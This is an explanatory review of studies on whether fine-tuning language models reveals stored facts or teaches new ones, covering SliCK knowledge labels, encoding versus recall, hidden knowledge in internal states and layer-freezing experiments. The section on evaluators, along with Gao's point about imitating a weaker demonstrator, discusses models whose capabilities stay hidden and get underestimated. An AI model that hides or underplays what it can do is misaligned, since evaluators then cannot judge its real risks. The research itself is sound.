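# Fine-Tuning on Unfamiliar Facts: Does It Reveal Knowledge or Confer It?

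## Fine-tuning, and the difference between revealing and conferring a fact

A large language model is a program that continues text. What it writes depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that developers set by training the model in stages. In the first and largest stage, pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights to predict each next word a little better. It can better predict the year in a sentence about Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth if its weights store the year 1882, so it learns most of its facts as a by-product of prediction.

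Fine-tuning is further training of the same weights on a smaller, chosen data set. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is an input and the output the developers want, such as a question and its answer. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, gives the usual reason for this step. A model that has only been pre-trained may answer a question, but it may just as well add more questions or remark that the question is important, since all of these follow questions in ordinary text. Fine-tuning on questions and answers makes it answer consistently.

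Often the fine-tuned model also gets more questions right. The training could have brought out something the model already knew or added something new, and the score would look the same either way. Studying single facts is a good way to tell the two apart.

### Questions with the books closed

To find out what a model's weights hold, researchers take away every other source of information. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, named this task closed-book question answering, after closed-book exams. The model gets only the question and has to answer from its weights, whereas in an open-book test it can also look through documents for the answer.

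Roberts and colleagues tested T5, a Google model that learned mainly by filling gaps in web text, in sizes from 220 million to 11 billion weights. They fine-tuned each size on questions and answers with no documents attached, then tested it on other questions. On TriviaQA, a collection from quiz-league websites, the smallest model scored 29.1% and the largest 50.1%. They interpreted such scores as a measure of what the model had stored in pre-training, with fine-tuning only teaching it to look that up. In support of this view, the largest model's score rose to 60.5% when, before fine-tuning, they gave it 100,000 extra steps of pre-training on Wikipedia sentences with names and dates blanked out. The fine-tuning questions stayed the same, so the gain came from the extra pre-training, but it is unclear how much was due to new facts and how much to practice at recalling old ones.

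A model may answer a question wrongly even if the answer was in its pre-training text. *NanoKnow* (2026) examines the nanochat models, whose pre-training text is open to inspection. All of them answered much more accurately when given a passage from that text containing the answer. So for many questions, the answer was in the training text, but the model still failed without the passage. Closed-book accuracy, measured without such a passage, cannot show whether the weights never stored the fact or stored it in a form that the question did not bring out.

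The length of fine-tuning also matters. Developers usually make several passes, called epochs, through the fine-tuning data. A model fits a training example once it answers the example's question as the data does. With enough epochs, a large model can fit nearly every example, by rote if necessary, but its accuracy on other questions may stall or fall. Developers therefore use early stopping, which means checking accuracy during training on a development set held out from the training data, and keeping the version of the model that scored highest.

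Accuracy on held-back questions can peak early in fine-tuning. T5's levelled off after a few hundred of 20,000 training steps. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, for 50 epochs. By then it fitted every training example, but its accuracy on the development set had usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs. Whether a claim about the effects of fine-tuning is true may therefore depend on how long the model was trained.

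### Where the answer came from

Fine-tuning reveals a fact if the weights already held it and training only made it accessible, and confers a fact if the weights acquired it from the fine-tuning data. Both definitions depend on how the model came to produce an answer, so the answer alone is not enough to tell which applies.

Gekhman and colleagues illustrate the format of their data with the question "Where is Paris located?", which we can safely assume any current model can answer. Suppose a model fresh from pre-training rambles when asked this, but replies "France" after fine-tuning on questions about other cities. The fine-tuning data didn't contain the answer, so fine-tuning revealed a fact the model already knew.

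In repeated attempts, PaLM 2-S never correctly answered the question "Where is Benedict located?" The expected answer is Hubbard County, in Minnesota, but its guesses included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. If the model answers "Hubbard County" after being fine-tuned on the question and its answer, the natural explanation is that fine-tuning conferred the fact, though the model may have encountered it once in pre-training and retained it too weakly to produce it when asked. Gekhman and colleagues classify the question as Unknown, a label they use only to claim that the model most likely doesn't know the fact.

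Facts like this one make a good test because they are arbitrary. No reasoning leads from the name Benedict to Hubbard County, so a model that gives the right answer either learned it somewhere or made a lucky guess. Learning one such fact is also little help with another, since knowing where Benedict is does not help a model answer who founded Science of Mind. Researchers can therefore fine-tune on some facts, test on held-out ones, and be fairly sure that a right answer did not come from the fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues also removed training examples whose subject or answer appeared in the test set. Each question also has a short answer that a program can check.

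Arithmetic is different, because a few hundred worked sums might teach a rule that covers sums outside the training data. If the model then answers a new sum correctly, we can't tell whether it learned the rule in pre-training or in fine-tuning.

In practice, the facts are not entirely arbitrary, and the test of whether a model already knows them is imperfect. Among the training questions in Gekhman and colleagues' data, PaLM 2-S failed every attempt on about 5% of those asking which country something is in, compared with 53% of those asking where a person was born. Some of that gap must exist because countries are better documented than birthplaces. But countries are also easier to guess, because there are few to choose from and a place name often hints at the local language.

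Roberts and colleagues reread 150 T5 answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong and found that only 62% really were. In 20 cases the answer differed from the key only in wording, in another 20 the key lacked a correct alternative, and 17 questions had no definite answer without more context. These scoring errors matter particularly when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning teaches it to phrase answers the way the key does, and part of a gain could come from phrasing alone.

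### Why an evaluator needs to know

People who test models for dangerous or valuable abilities often want to know the best a model can do, which a plain prompt may not show. They use elicitation, any procedure meant to bring out what a model can already do. Fine-tuning is one such procedure. The evaluator fine-tunes the model, tests it, and treats the score as evidence about what the model could do before fine-tuning.

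That reading is sound only if the fine-tuning revealed knowledge the model already had. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions about some hazardous process correctly before fine-tuning and 60 after. If the original weights already held the 40 additional answers, the original model is more dangerous than it seemed, and somebody else may find an easier way to extract them. If the fine-tuning data contained those answers, the new score mostly reflects the data set.

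*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for the distinction between revealing and conferring knowledge, and calls the distinction essential for capability evaluation and safety. An evaluator cannot tell which has happened from the training method alone. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning is not automatically elicitation, because good enough demonstrations may teach the model behaviour it would never have produced on its own. Conversely, reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and learns from their scores, may only amplify behaviour that was already available.

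### The hypothesis that fine-tuning teaches style

Most of the later experiments build on two ideas from before 2024. One is what Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis in *LIMA*. Under this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, the training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant, teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment.

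"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning a 65-billion-weight LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, 200 were written by the researchers, and 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers then compared the model's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They judged its response equal to or better than that of GPT-4, the strongest model of the time, in 43% of cases, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. It also tended to beat a copy of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

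A thousand examples cannot contain much of what an assistant needs to know about recipes, travel and parenting, so the content of those responses must have come from pre-training. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can reveal a great deal of knowledge, but much weaker evidence that it cannot confer any, because the experiment did not try to teach the model a new fact and then test for it. The crowd workers also chose the responses they preferred, and preference is a loose measure of accuracy.

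Later work examined this gap. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objected that the supporting experiments had mainly tested chat, where cosmetic changes can help a lot, and asked whether a model can learn information from after its pre-training cutoff. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to measure the superficial part of alignment by isolating it, adding it alone to a base model, and comparing the result with the fully aligned model. The superficial part accounted for much of the effect, especially in safety and detoxification, but not all of it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes much of the dispute to imprecise wording. Supporters had variously cited how few examples a model needs, how few weights have to change, and how well a model can perform without further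 training, while critics had interpreted "knowledge" and "capabilities" in ways that suited them.

### The conjecture that unknown answers teach guessing

The other idea is a warning: training a model on answers it does not know may teach it to make answers up. An early version is in Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate human demonstrations, and supervised fine-tuning is a case of it. The trouble starts when the human knows something the model does not. Let *x* be what the human writes and *h* the information that only the human has. A model that imitates *x* without access to *h* has to average over the possibilities:

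$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this average is equivalent to picking some *h* at random, in proportion to the probability the model assigns it, and then writing as if the model had observed that *h*. In the Benedict example, the human knows the county and states it flatly, while the model picks Louisiana or Texas and states that just as flatly. Gao also described the reverse case, in which a model that knows more than its demonstrator learns to perform as badly as the demonstrator. People may then underestimate what the model knows, an error that should also concern evaluators.

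In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made the argument in terms of single facts. According to The Decoder, he compared a model's stored facts to a knowledge graph, a web of linked facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers off the graph. If the fine-tuning data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars* and the answer is in the graph, the model learns to output what it has stored. But if the data include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film and *Solo* is not in the graph, the model learns to answer anyway, and so learns to hallucinate, or give false answers as if they were true. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate more often because they store fewer facts than ChatGPT.

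Goldberg wrote the argument out at length that April and framed it as a dilemma. When a model is trained on an answer it does not know, it may memorise that one question and answer, which does no harm but achieves little, or it may generalise from them, as developers normally hope, and learn to make things up. He concluded that developers need reinforcement learning, where invented answers score badly in the long run.

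In the comments under the post, one reader asked how a model could learn to lie from answers that are all true. Under the conjecture, the answer about Benedict is true, but training on it teaches the model to name a county with nothing in its weights to go on, and that habit will produce false answers elsewhere. Another reader's objection is harder to dismiss. Schulman seems to assume that fine-tuning leaves the stored facts alone, but if training changes all the weights, the new fact may join the graph much as it would in pre-training, which nobody claims teaches models to lie. A third reader pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT results, in which supervised fine-tuned models hallucinated less than models that also had reinforcement learning. Someone replied that this held only for the largest model.

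The exchange could not get much further without measurements, but these were hard to make. Goldberg's argument divides training answers into ones the model knows and ones it does not, and he acknowledged that he had no way to tell which were which.

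## When a model counts as knowing a fact

Gekhman and colleagues supplied the test that Goldberg lacked, which they called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They ask a model the same question many times and count the correct answers. If no answer is correct, they classify the fact as Unknown to that model. Researchers using other methods have since found facts in models that never produced them when asked. Anyone who claims that fine-tuning conferred an Unknown fact therefore needs to know how reliable the label is.

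### One question, 170 answers

To get usable answers from PaLM 2-S before fine-tuning, Gekhman and colleagues gave it a few-shot prompt, which is a handful of solved examples followed by the question. For a question about Ron Konopka's occupation (the expected answer is geneticist), the prompt gives the occupations of four other people (a film director, an actor, a philosopher and a politician) and then leaves Konopka's blank. The examples show the model what sort of answer to give without telling it anything about Konopka.

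Changing the examples in a prompt can change the model's answer, so for each type of question the researchers drew ten prompts, each with a different random set of four examples. They collected 17 answers per prompt. One was the greedy answer, which the model builds by choosing the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) at every step. The other 16 were random samples at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature of 0 the model always gives its greedy answer, and at higher temperatures it chooses less probable tokens more often.

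Each question thus has 10 greedy answers and 160 sampled ones. The researchers define $P_{\text{Correct}}(q,a;M,T)$ as the probability that model $M$ gives the correct answer $a$ to question $q$ at temperature $T$. The fraction of correct greedy answers estimates it for $T=0$, and the fraction of correct samples estimates it for $T>0$. These two numbers place every fact in one of four classes:

| Class | Greedy answers ($T=0$) | Sampled answers ($T>0$) | Example | Share of questions | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
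|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | Some correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% | 1.8% |

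The questions come from EntityQuestions, a collection generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The shares are those Gekhman and colleagues report for the whole collection. Their counts for the training questions give slightly different shares of 24, 25, 17 and 34%. The last column gives accuracy on held-out questions after the researchers fine-tuned the model on a natural mix of the four classes and stopped early.

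The threshold separating Known from Unknown is low, since one correct answer in 170 makes a fact Known. Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model which sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact. That is less convincing where the right answer is easy to guess. PaLM 2-S's greedy answers for Scott McGrew's occupation included film director and actor, and its samples included musician and journalist. A model that knew nothing about McGrew could give the right answer by guessing common occupations.

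The scoring has the opposite effect, because an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the expected one. When the researchers reread 100 answers that didn't match, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases, and four were either broader or narrower than the expected answer.

Gekhman and colleagues decided against inventing facts, although this would be a neater way to get ones that a model cannot know. If both the subject and the answer were invented, the experiment would cover only a small part of what happens in practice, because a model usually knows something about a subject and lacks one particular fact about it. If the subject were real and only the answer invented, training may overwrite a fact instead of adding one. For example, teaching a model that Barack Obama was born in London interferes with its stored knowledge that he was born in Honolulu.

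### Checking the Unknown label

Gekhman and colleagues checked SliCK against the model's performance after fine-tuning, because there is no list of what a model truly knows. If a fact is unknown, the model should still get it wrong after training on other facts. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on five different mixes of the classes, and accuracy on Unknown test questions peaked at 3.2%, in an extreme case where the model trained for 50 epochs on Unknown examples alone.

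Gekhman and colleagues also compared SliCK with P(True), a score that Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022. A researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability that the model assigns to "true". Gekhman and colleagues always proposed the correct answer and classed the fact as unknown if the score fell below a threshold. They tried every possible threshold. When the two methods classed the same share of test questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered many more of the questions in P(True)'s unknown class than in SliCK's. SliCK did worse with fewer than ten prompts. They describe the comparison as preliminary, but it suggests that asking repeatedly, with varied prompts, is worth the extra computation.

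From the 3.2% figure they infer that SliCK wrongly labels at most about 3% of these facts as Unknown. This only follows if fine-tuning would bring out any fact that the weights hold. But the fine-tuned model gets much the same bare question as before and again has to answer at once. If the model failed to give a fact in the 170 attempts because a bare question does not bring it out, it would probably still fail after fine-tuning. The check is good evidence that the model rarely produces Unknown facts in ordinary question answering, but it provides little evidence about whether the weights hold them.

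### Encoding and recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) devised separate tests for whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it. To test for storage, which they call encoding, they recreated the conditions under which the model probably learned the fact.

One of the tested facts comes from the Wikipedia article on Love and Money, a band from Glasgow. The model is given the start of the article, which says that three former members of the band Friends Again formed the group with a bassist. The text stops just before the bassist's name, and the model has to continue it with "Bobby Paterson". Assistant models are better at answering questions than at continuing articles, so a second version of the test ends the same passage with a question about the bassist. Success in either version shows that the model encodes the fact.

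To count as knowing the fact, the model has to answer four questions without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, one in wording close to the article's and one in conversational wording. The other two name Paterson and ask for the band.

The model answers each question $q$ eight times, and another model grades the answers. The grade $g(q)$ is the number of correct answers divided by the number of answers that were clearly correct or incorrect. If $\mathcal{E}_f$ is the set of encoding tasks for a fact $f$, and $Q_f$ the set of four questions, the definitions are:

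$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in \mathcal{E}_f \text{ with } g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for all } q \in Q_f$$

A model counts as encoding a fact if it reproduces the fact in at least one suitable context, because even one success is evidence that the weights hold it. To count as knowing the fact, the model must succeed in all of these contexts, because Calderon and colleagues think that a model which really knows something should still succeed when the wording or direction changes.

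The researchers built a benchmark, WikiProfile, around these definitions. A Gemini model picked out facts from 10,000 Wikipedia pages that were hard to guess and unlikely to change, wrote questions about them, and used Google Search to remove any questions with more than one answer. If one question about a fact failed, the fact was dropped. After a manual check, 2,150 facts remained, each with the two encoding tasks, the four knowledge questions and four multiple-choice versions of those questions. They tested 13 models and collected more than four million answers.

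The table shows five of the models. Gemma 3 is a family of smaller Google models with openly available weights, and "thinking" means writing intermediate text before answering.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | Encoded, not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
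| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

Calderon and colleagues report that the frontier models encode 95 to 98% of the facts, a range that includes Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 but not GPT-5.2. They give the share of facts that these models cannot recall without thinking as 25 to 33% in the introduction but 26 to 34% in the results. The per-model figures match the range in the results.

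These numbers depend on how the facts were tested and where they came from. The encoding test gives the model a passage of about 100 words, and a strong model might sometimes guess the missing name from it. The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passage alone is usually not enough to produce the answer, but a larger model has more related knowledge to guess with. Developers are also likely to include Wikipedia in pre-training, so a model that encodes 98% of Wikipedia facts may encode a smaller share of facts in general.

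This standard for knowledge requires a model to answer both direct and reverse questions about a fact, whereas SliCK counts only direct questions. A model that always names the bassist but cannot name the band does not meet it. GPT-5 could answer the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. If only the direct questions counted, it would fail to recall about 17% of the facts it encodes, about half the headline figure of a third.

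The gap between encoding and recall is still large, and it is widest for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Among the facts it encoded, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. This matters for fine-tuning experiments because researchers looking for facts a model does not know will end up with obscure ones.

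The results on reverse questions support the same conclusion. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones when the model had to produce the answer, but no harder when it could choose from four options, where they were slightly easier for most models. If the weights had linked the band to the bassist but not the bassist to the band, reverse questions should have been harder in both formats.

### Recalling a fact by thinking

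In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model encoded but did not know directly. It recovered a much smaller share of the facts that a model did not encode (Calderon and colleagues report 5 to 15% in one place and 5 to 20% in another).

Thinking made these models correct more consistently, though it isn't obvious why, since no reasoning leads to a bassist's name. More varied answers can't explain the improvement, because variety only helps a correct answer turn up by chance. The Gemma models, by contrast, had no special training in thinking, and the researchers only prompted them to reason step by step. They then gave at least one correct answer to more questions but became less consistent, which is what extra variety would produce.

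The model may also work out the answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that has not stored where the band Oasis played its first gig. It might recall that Oasis formed in Manchester and that a Manchester club called the Boardwalk put on early gigs by new bands, and infer the right venue. The researchers believe that thinking usually helps the model recall the stored fact itself. Their main reasons are that the gains were concentrated on encoded facts and that the questions needed no chain of reasoning. They acknowledge that the first reason is weaker than it looks, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

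Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning brought out correct answers to simple factual questions that were otherwise practically unreachable. According to Calderon and colleagues, this work identified two mechanisms. The additional text gives the model room for more computation, and the related facts it writes down prime it to recall the one it needs. Priming also means that a false fact in the reasoning makes a false final answer more likely.

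Models may also need to be told to think step by step to recall facts as well as they can. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without this instruction. The models didn't need it for mathematics, but they recalled facts less well without it. Reinforcement learning could then teach them to recall facts better.

Thinking doesn't change a model's weights, so if a model gives an arbitrary fact only when it thinks, and it neither guessed nor inferred the answer, the weights must already have held that fact. SliCK's few-shot prompts call for an immediate answer, so even 170 of them could easily miss such a fact.

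### Answers a model can rank but not produce

In all of these tests the model has to write the answer, or at least pick it from a list. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether a model's internal computations can identify a correct answer that the model would not produce. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Let $S(q,a)$ be a score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $\Omega$ the set of all pairs consisting of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible incorrect one $\tilde a$. The degree of knowledge is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

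$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Knowledge is perfect when $K_q = 1$. The full definition averages over different wordings of the question, though the experiment used only one.

The result depends on where the score comes from. An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to output tokens. The researchers tried three: the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). An internal score can also use the hidden states, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text. For their internal score, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell correct answers from incorrect ones using a weighted sum of those numbers. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a significantly higher average $K$ than any external score.

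They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the model's greedy answer, and had another model judge which were correct. The expected answer was missing for 64% of questions, so they added it by hand.

One question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012, and "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples. The researchers show scores for two correct and four incorrect candidates, which make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking by the probability of writing the answer got three pairs right, ranking by P(True) got five, and ranking by the classifier's score got all eight.

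The classifier beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, so a model can still confirm, when asked, some answers it cannot readily write.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. These include 7.2% of all questions (9% by a looser count) for which the model gave the expected answer a probability below 1%, but the classifier still ranked that answer above every incorrect candidate using the model's internal states. Dividing 7.2 by 56 suggests that these were roughly one in eight of the questions the model never answered correctly. SliCK takes only 170 answers, so it would probably have classed nearly all of these facts as Unknown.

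### What the classifier may add

The classifier was also trained, so some of the knowledge credited to the model may have come from the classifier. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 separate questions and removed any that also appeared in the test. They mostly used questions to which the model already knew the answer, pairing its correct greedy answer with an incorrect one it had sampled. Otherwise the classifier might have learned to detect whether the model knew the answer to a question, which wouldn't help it choose between answers to the same question.

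The classifier is therefore unlikely to have memorised the test facts, but it could have learned shortcuts. The same record label or manufacturer can be the right answer to many questions, and the filters the researchers list do not prevent a company from appearing in both the training and test sets. The form of the answers may also have been a clue. Every correct training answer matched the wording of the data set exactly, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature. The classifier might have learned what an answer from the data set looks like, which would favour the answers that the researchers later added by hand. It also had thousands of labelled examples to learn from, while the external scores had none.

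Shortcuts like these probably cannot explain the whole result. Many of the incorrect candidates were also well-formed names of people or companies, so form alone should seldom put the right answer first. The experiment is good evidence that some hidden knowledge exists. The 40% figure is less certain, because using a different classifier, or giving the external scores some training of their own, could raise or lower it.

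Using output probabilities avoids the problem of a trained classifier. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) checked whether the correct answer appeared among a model's most probable tokens. For Llama 3 8B on questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, it was the top token 17.2% of the time and among the top five 57.9% of the time. However, they counted a token as a match if it shared just three consecutive characters with the answer. The model's answers were correct at most 9.8% of the time on any part of the same data, so the rule seems too lenient even for the top token.

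Another experiment by Tao and colleagues is more persuasive because it counts the answers the models gave. The prompts had allowed the models to reply "unsure". When the researchers blocked that reply, the accuracy of Llama 3 70B on the most common DBpedia subjects rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. Some of the new answers may have been lucky guesses, but the model had evidently been replying "unsure" to some questions it could answer correctly.

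### One fact under three definitions

A model's pre-training data might include the Wikipedia article on an imaginary novel, *The Salt Ledger* by Ida Verhoest, a few times. If the model names more famous authors in all 170 answers to SliCK's prompts about who wrote the novel, SliCK classifies the fact as Unknown.

Calderon and colleagues would give the model the part of the article that comes before the author's name. Suppose the model then writes "Ida Verhoest" in six of eight attempts. Then $g(q) = 0.75$, and the model encodes the fact. Suppose also that it gets all four questions wrong without the article, so it does not know the fact directly. If it answers all four correctly after thinking, the fact is recallable with thinking; otherwise it is a recall failure.

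For the ranking test, suppose the sampled answers contain 20 different incorrect names, and we add Verhoest's. The best external score ranks her above only five of them, so $K = 0.25$. The classifier ranks her above all 20, so $K = 1$. By this definition, the model knows the author perfectly, but the knowledge is hidden.

SliCK can also be the most lenient of the three. Suppose another model names Verhoest in every greedy answer but cannot name the novel when asked what she wrote. SliCK classifies the fact as HighlyKnown, while Calderon and colleagues would say the model does not know it. The ranking test covers only the question about the author, so the external and internal scores might both be $K = 1$, which would indicate no hidden knowledge.

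The disagreement over the first model shows why a model's failure to produce a fact doesn't prove that the fact isn't stored. SliCK's label accurately describes what happened when researchers asked a certain kind of question 170 times. To treat it as a claim about the weights, we have to assume that a stored fact would have come out at least once, and the experiments with source passages, thinking and hidden states all give reason to doubt that.

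It is hard to say how often the assumption fails for PaLM 2-S. The models that encoded nearly everything in WikiProfile are much stronger, and the facts came from a source they had probably trained on. Smaller models encoded fewer of the same facts: Gemma 3 27B failed on 23% and the 4B version on 57%. The estimate of one in eight comes from models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and it depends on a classifier whose success may not be due entirely to what those models knew. PaLM 2-S may well have lacked most of its Unknown facts, but probably not all of them.

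## How quickly known and unknown facts are fitted

When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on a mixture of Known and Unknown facts, the model fitted most of the Known facts within a few epochs but needed many more for the Unknown ones. This difference makes the labels useful even though they are imperfect.

### Fifty passes through 6,142 questions

Gekhman and colleagues built data sets that differed only in their share of Unknown facts, which ranged from none to all. They randomly picked 12 of the 24 relations in EntityQuestions, a relation being a type of fact such as where a person was born. Each data set had 6,142 questions. They got this total by adding up the size of the smallest class in each relation, which let them fill a whole data set from any one class.

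They also kept the mix of relations the same in every data set. Otherwise the comparison would have been badly skewed. In the full training collection, the two relations whose answers are countries, which are easy to guess, supply half of the HighlyKnown facts but only 4% of the Unknown ones.

Training updated all the model's weights after each batch of 128 questions, for 48 updates per epoch and 2,400 over 50 epochs. After each epoch, the researchers checked which training questions the model answered correctly.

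With equal numbers of Known and Unknown facts, development accuracy peaked when the model had fitted most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. This early-stopping point came at 5 to 10 epochs, or roughly 240 to 480 updates, and the same pattern appeared in every mix. The model learned the remaining Unknown examples more slowly, but had fitted them by epoch 50. Gekhman and colleagues write that models "struggle" to take in new facts through fine-tuning, and they explain in a footnote that they mean only slow convergence. Removing the Unknown examples hardly changed test accuracy at early stopping, which is consistent with the model having learned little from them by then.

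The model fits some Known facts better than others before fine-tuning. PaLM 2-S already answered HighlyKnown questions correctly when its prompt included solved examples, so fine-tuning only had to get it to do the same without them. Its greedy answers to WeaklyKnown questions were all wrong, so it initially fitted those examples no better than Unknown ones, though it ranked the right answer higher.

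### Format first, facts later

Gekhman and colleagues used a single model, partly because sorting the questions into classes took more than 15 million answers. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on three openly available models, two versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights and a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Most of its detailed results come from the smallest Qwen model.

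They simplified the design by keeping only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. They trained on 8,000 of each and held out further HighlyKnown facts for testing. The questions covered four relations, which were the country a place is in, capitals, the language of a work and its country of origin. They sorted the facts using 20 attempts per question, compared with 170 for Gekhman and colleagues, so a fact could more easily be labelled Unknown.

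Training had two stages. In the first one or two epochs, the 1.5-billion-weight model reached near-perfect accuracy on the Known training facts, and its accuracy on the held-out ones peaked at 93%. Its accuracy on the Unknown facts climbed only after that, while its accuracy on the held-out facts fell by about 15 percentage points. When the researchers left the Unknown facts out of the data, there was no second stage and held-out accuracy stayed level. Both larger models went through the same two stages.

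Kaplan and colleagues interpret the first stage as the model learning the format, which is to reply to a question with a short answer. They found a sign of this in a related experiment with invented places, where they measured how far the model's hidden states for real, held-out place names moved during training. Within the first epoch, these states shifted by about 5% (in cosine distance, which measures a change of direction), whether the invented places had realistic names or random codes. An adjustment to the format should produce this kind of shift, because it would not depend on which names the model is learning.

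Epoch counts are hard to compare across the two studies. Kaplan and colleagues used batches of 16, so 16,000 examples gave them 1,000 updates per epoch, about 20 times as many as in the PaLM 2-S experiment. Their learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was also five times higher. In both studies, the models fitted the Known facts well before most of the Unknown facts.

### Training one part of the model

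If a model learns the format and the facts at different times, it may be possible for it to learn one without the other. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by freezing some of the model's weights, or leaving them unchanged, while training the rest. Models like Qwen consist mostly of two alternating kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, for example from a name in the question to the place where the answer will begin. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, and earlier research linked them especially, though not exclusively, with storing facts. Each feed-forward layer in Qwen contains three large weight matrices, called gate, up and down.

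The table gives the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-weight model after training.

| Weights trained | Known facts in the training data | Unknown facts in the training data | Held-out Known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 0.946 | 0.010 | 0.931 |
| Down matrices only | 0.956 | 0.086 | 0.918 |
| Gate and up matrices only | 0.977 | 0.242 | 0.883 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.997 | 0.941 | 0.782 |
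| Everything | 0.990 | 0.946 | 0.780 |
| Everything, on Known facts alone | 0.999 | – | 0.958 |

When only its attention layers were trained, the model learned to answer questions but learned almost none of the new facts. It also did nearly as well on Known facts it had never trained on (0.931) as on those it had (0.946), so it gained little from training on those particular facts. Training all the layers on Known facts alone left a wider gap (0.958 against 0.999), which suggests that the model was also memorising some answers it would otherwise have got wrong. This is good evidence that learning how to answer is separable from storing new answers, and that a model can do the first without the second.

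However, the experiment has only shown that the model can learn the format without the facts. Training the feed-forward layers taught it both, and no version of the experiment taught it the facts alone. It is hard to see how one could, because the test for a fact is whether the model gives it as an answer, which requires the format.

It is also unclear why the attention layers failed to learn the facts. The fact that they have fewer weights than the feed-forward layers cannot fully explain this. Kaplan and colleagues also tried LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. With these matrices throughout the model, LoRA fitted about 95% of the Unknown facts, even at a setting with far fewer trainable numbers than the attention layers contain. The learning rate may also have contributed. The researchers chose it partly by how quickly the model learned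 Unknown facts, and a rate that suits full training may be too low for attention layers alone. With a higher rate or a longer run, the attention layers might have fitted more than 1% of the facts.

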